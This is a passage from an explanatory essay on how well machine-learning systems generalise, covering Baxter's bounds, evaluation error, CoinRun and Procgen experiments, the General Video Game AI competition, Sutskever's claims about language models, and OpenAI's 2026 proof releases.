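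Baxter's general guarantee requires far more data than this. Even for the simplest families, it requires about 130,000 tasks, with at least 6,400 examples of each, to give 95% confidence that the error on new tasks is at most 10 percentage points above the error on the training tasks. These figures are cautious because they have to cover every possible source, and the program that learned Japanese characters succeeded with 400 tasks.

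The same two errors affect anyone who tests a finished system. Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks in a source and 50% of the time on the other half, so its true average is 70%. The table shows the standard error, which is roughly how far a tester's estimate typically is from 70%.

| Tasks tested | Items per task | Total items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 9.0 points |
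| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

Increasing the number of items from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly improves the estimate if there are still only 20 tasks, but spreading the original 1,000 items over 1,000 tasks reduces the error by more than two thirds.

Even when the average is accurate, a system can fail completely on some tasks. If the average error over all tasks is 5%, as many as one task in ten could have an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The theory does not rule out that these are the easiest tasks. A system can therefore do well on new tasks on average and still not be general in the difficulty-based sense.

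The theory also requires new tasks to come from the same source as the old ones. That is reasonable for Japanese characters, but nobody knows how to draw a random sample from everything people might ask an assistant to do.

### Training on more levels of a game

Video games are useful for studying the effect of wider training because a computer can generate any number of levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues created a game called CoinRun for this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The researchers trained a simple neural network and a deeper one on different numbers of levels, with the same total amount of practice, then tested them on new levels. The last row of the table is for networks that got a new level every time in training.

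| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks completed nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The gap shrank with more training levels, much faster for the deeper network. Other games needed even more levels to close the gap. In a game of random mazes, a network trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them and 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared only at 128,000 mazes.

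These averages combine levels from CoinRun's three grades of difficulty, so we can't tell from the table whether the remaining failures are on hard or easy levels.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 16 games, known as Procgen. The programs needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game to close the gap. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved results on the training levels themselves. This is unusual, because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. The researchers think that varied levels act as a curriculum and teach skills that are useful on many of them.

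They also tried giving the levels in a fixed order and sending each program back to the first level whenever it failed. The programs became good at the first several levels, but switching to random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The choice of levels can matter as much as their number. In Seaquest, another game that Balla and colleagues used, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. One program trained on the first two levels and won 70%, 15% and 10% of its games on the other three. When the researchers replaced one of the training levels with a level where divers appeared five times as often, the same type of program won every game on all five levels. This result slightly overstates the program's success, because the researchers left out one of the three training runs, in which the program failed to learn.

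The results of these studies are strong evidence that practice on more levels of a game brings success on more levels of the same game. Because each program trained on a single game, the results don't show that practice on more games would bring success on other games.

### Playing unfamiliar games

The General Video Game AI competition tests programs on games that neither they nor their developers have seen. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains that in contests based on a single game, such as car racing, entrants kept adding tricks that worked only for that game. In the competition's main track, programs have 40 milliseconds before each move to try out possible actions in a simulator of the new game, and they don't learn through practice.

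By 2018, even the best programs rarely won more than about half their games, and there were many games they hardly ever won. Most improvements to the standard methods helped with only some of the games. YOLOBOT, which won four of the single-player contests between 2015 and 2018, achieved much of its breadth by combining several specialised playing methods and choosing between them.

A program can generalise to new games but still fail to generalise to new conditions. In one study, researchers gave the winners of the 2014 and 2015 contests inaccurate simulators, or sometimes prevented a program's chosen move from taking effect. The strong programs got worse, and the organisers' simple example programs rose to the top of the ranking. YOLOBOT did particularly badly with the noise.

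### Sutskever's claim about language models

Developers have also trained language models on many tasks in the hope that the models could handle new ones. *On the Measure of a Model* mentions three such models, T0, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML, but gives no results to show how well this worked. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning in a growing number of artificial environments, such as sets of programming problems with automatic scoring.

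In 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it brings back the first. He found it hard to reconcile this with the models' high scores on difficult tests.

Sutskever compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought models were an even more extreme case than the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then create more. He also suspected that developers design training environments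 with public tests in mind, which would make scores rise faster than the models' usefulness.

Patel saw two possible responses. Developers could keep adding environments, which would add breadth one piece at a time, or they could look for a way of training that generalises, so that practice in one environment improves performance in others.

Sutskever's claim can be true even if the generalisation gap is tiny, since a model can do equally well on old and new competition problems and still be poor at other programming. His claim has two parts. The first is that models need far more experience than people to reach the same skill, which is very plausible for their training as a whole, because a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the text that a large model learns from. The second is that a model's skills carry over to different work less well than a person's. He supported this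 with an analogy and some examples, but no measurements.

Some evidence since 2025 counts against a simple version of the claim. GPT-6 Astra learned quickly in the ARC-AGI-3 games, although it had far more prior training than any person.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Many test scores are hard to interpret because the answers may have leaked into the training data. New mathematical proofs avoid this problem, since a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist during its training.

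In February 2026, the First Proof challenge came close to this standard by using ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that none of the problems had appeared on the internet. OpenAI's chief scientist said that an internal model had probably solved at least five, after first claiming six. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company tried all ten, so it didn't choose only problems the model could solve. But ten is a small sample, so if the problems were a random draw from problems of this kind, five successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the model's success rate.

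That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems in fields ranging from geometry to cryptography. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the model solved ten problems out of 20 or ten out of 1,000.

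OpenAI did give the number of attempts for a much larger release in October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems and organised the results into 372 groups. The model therefore solved or made some progress on about 9% of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors.

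These were unsolved research problems, so failing on the other 3,600 or so doesn't mean the model failed on easy tasks. The nine per cent figure also combines full solutions with partial progress, and the problems weren't a random sample of open problems, so we can't use it to estimate how often the model would succeed on others.

A problem listed as open may also have a forgotten solution. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that in October 2025, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. In May 2026, Bloom co-signed a paper confirming that an OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a question Erdős had asked in 1946.

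### The part people played

People contributed to some of these results. For the ten advances, the model found the arguments, and people then used it to prepare the manuscripts. The model later translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People's help with the write-up does little to weaken the evidence that the model generalised, because the model had already found the arguments.

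Help before or during the search matters more. A person can raise a model's success rate by choosing problems that suit it. They may also steer the search and supply the idea that makes the proof work, in which case the success belongs to both. The October release left less room for steering because most problems went to the model in a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

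### What each side can infer

The proofs show that models can solve new problems, not just repeat answers from their training data. That rules out one reading of Sutskever, that models can't solve new problems, but it doesn't refute his actual claim, which was about how models compare with people. His first student would also solve new problems after 10,000 hours of practice. A model that has trained on a huge amount of mathematics and then proves a new theorem has generalised within mathematics, perhaps very far, but it may still be unreliable at fixing bugs.

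The proofs also vary in how far they go beyond what was known. One may combine familiar methods in a new way, while another needs a construction that nobody had thought of. The second is stronger evidence of generalisation, but both count equally towards the total of 372.

Even if Sutskever is right, a model's failures elsewhere don't show that it memorised the proofs, and its enormous training data doesn't show that it learns every new task more slowly than a person. To compare how well skills carry over, researchers would have to give people and models the same practice on a new skill, then test both on related tasks they hadn't practised.

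Researchers could test the effect of wider training by repeating the CoinRun experiment with kinds of work in place of levels. They would train copies of one language model on 1, 10 or 100 kinds of work, with the same total amount of training, and test every copy on kinds that none of them had been trained on. If success on the new kinds rose with the number of training kinds, wider training would be making the model more general through generalisation. If it stayed flat, developers would have to add each kind of work separately, as DeepMind did with MuZero's 57 games.
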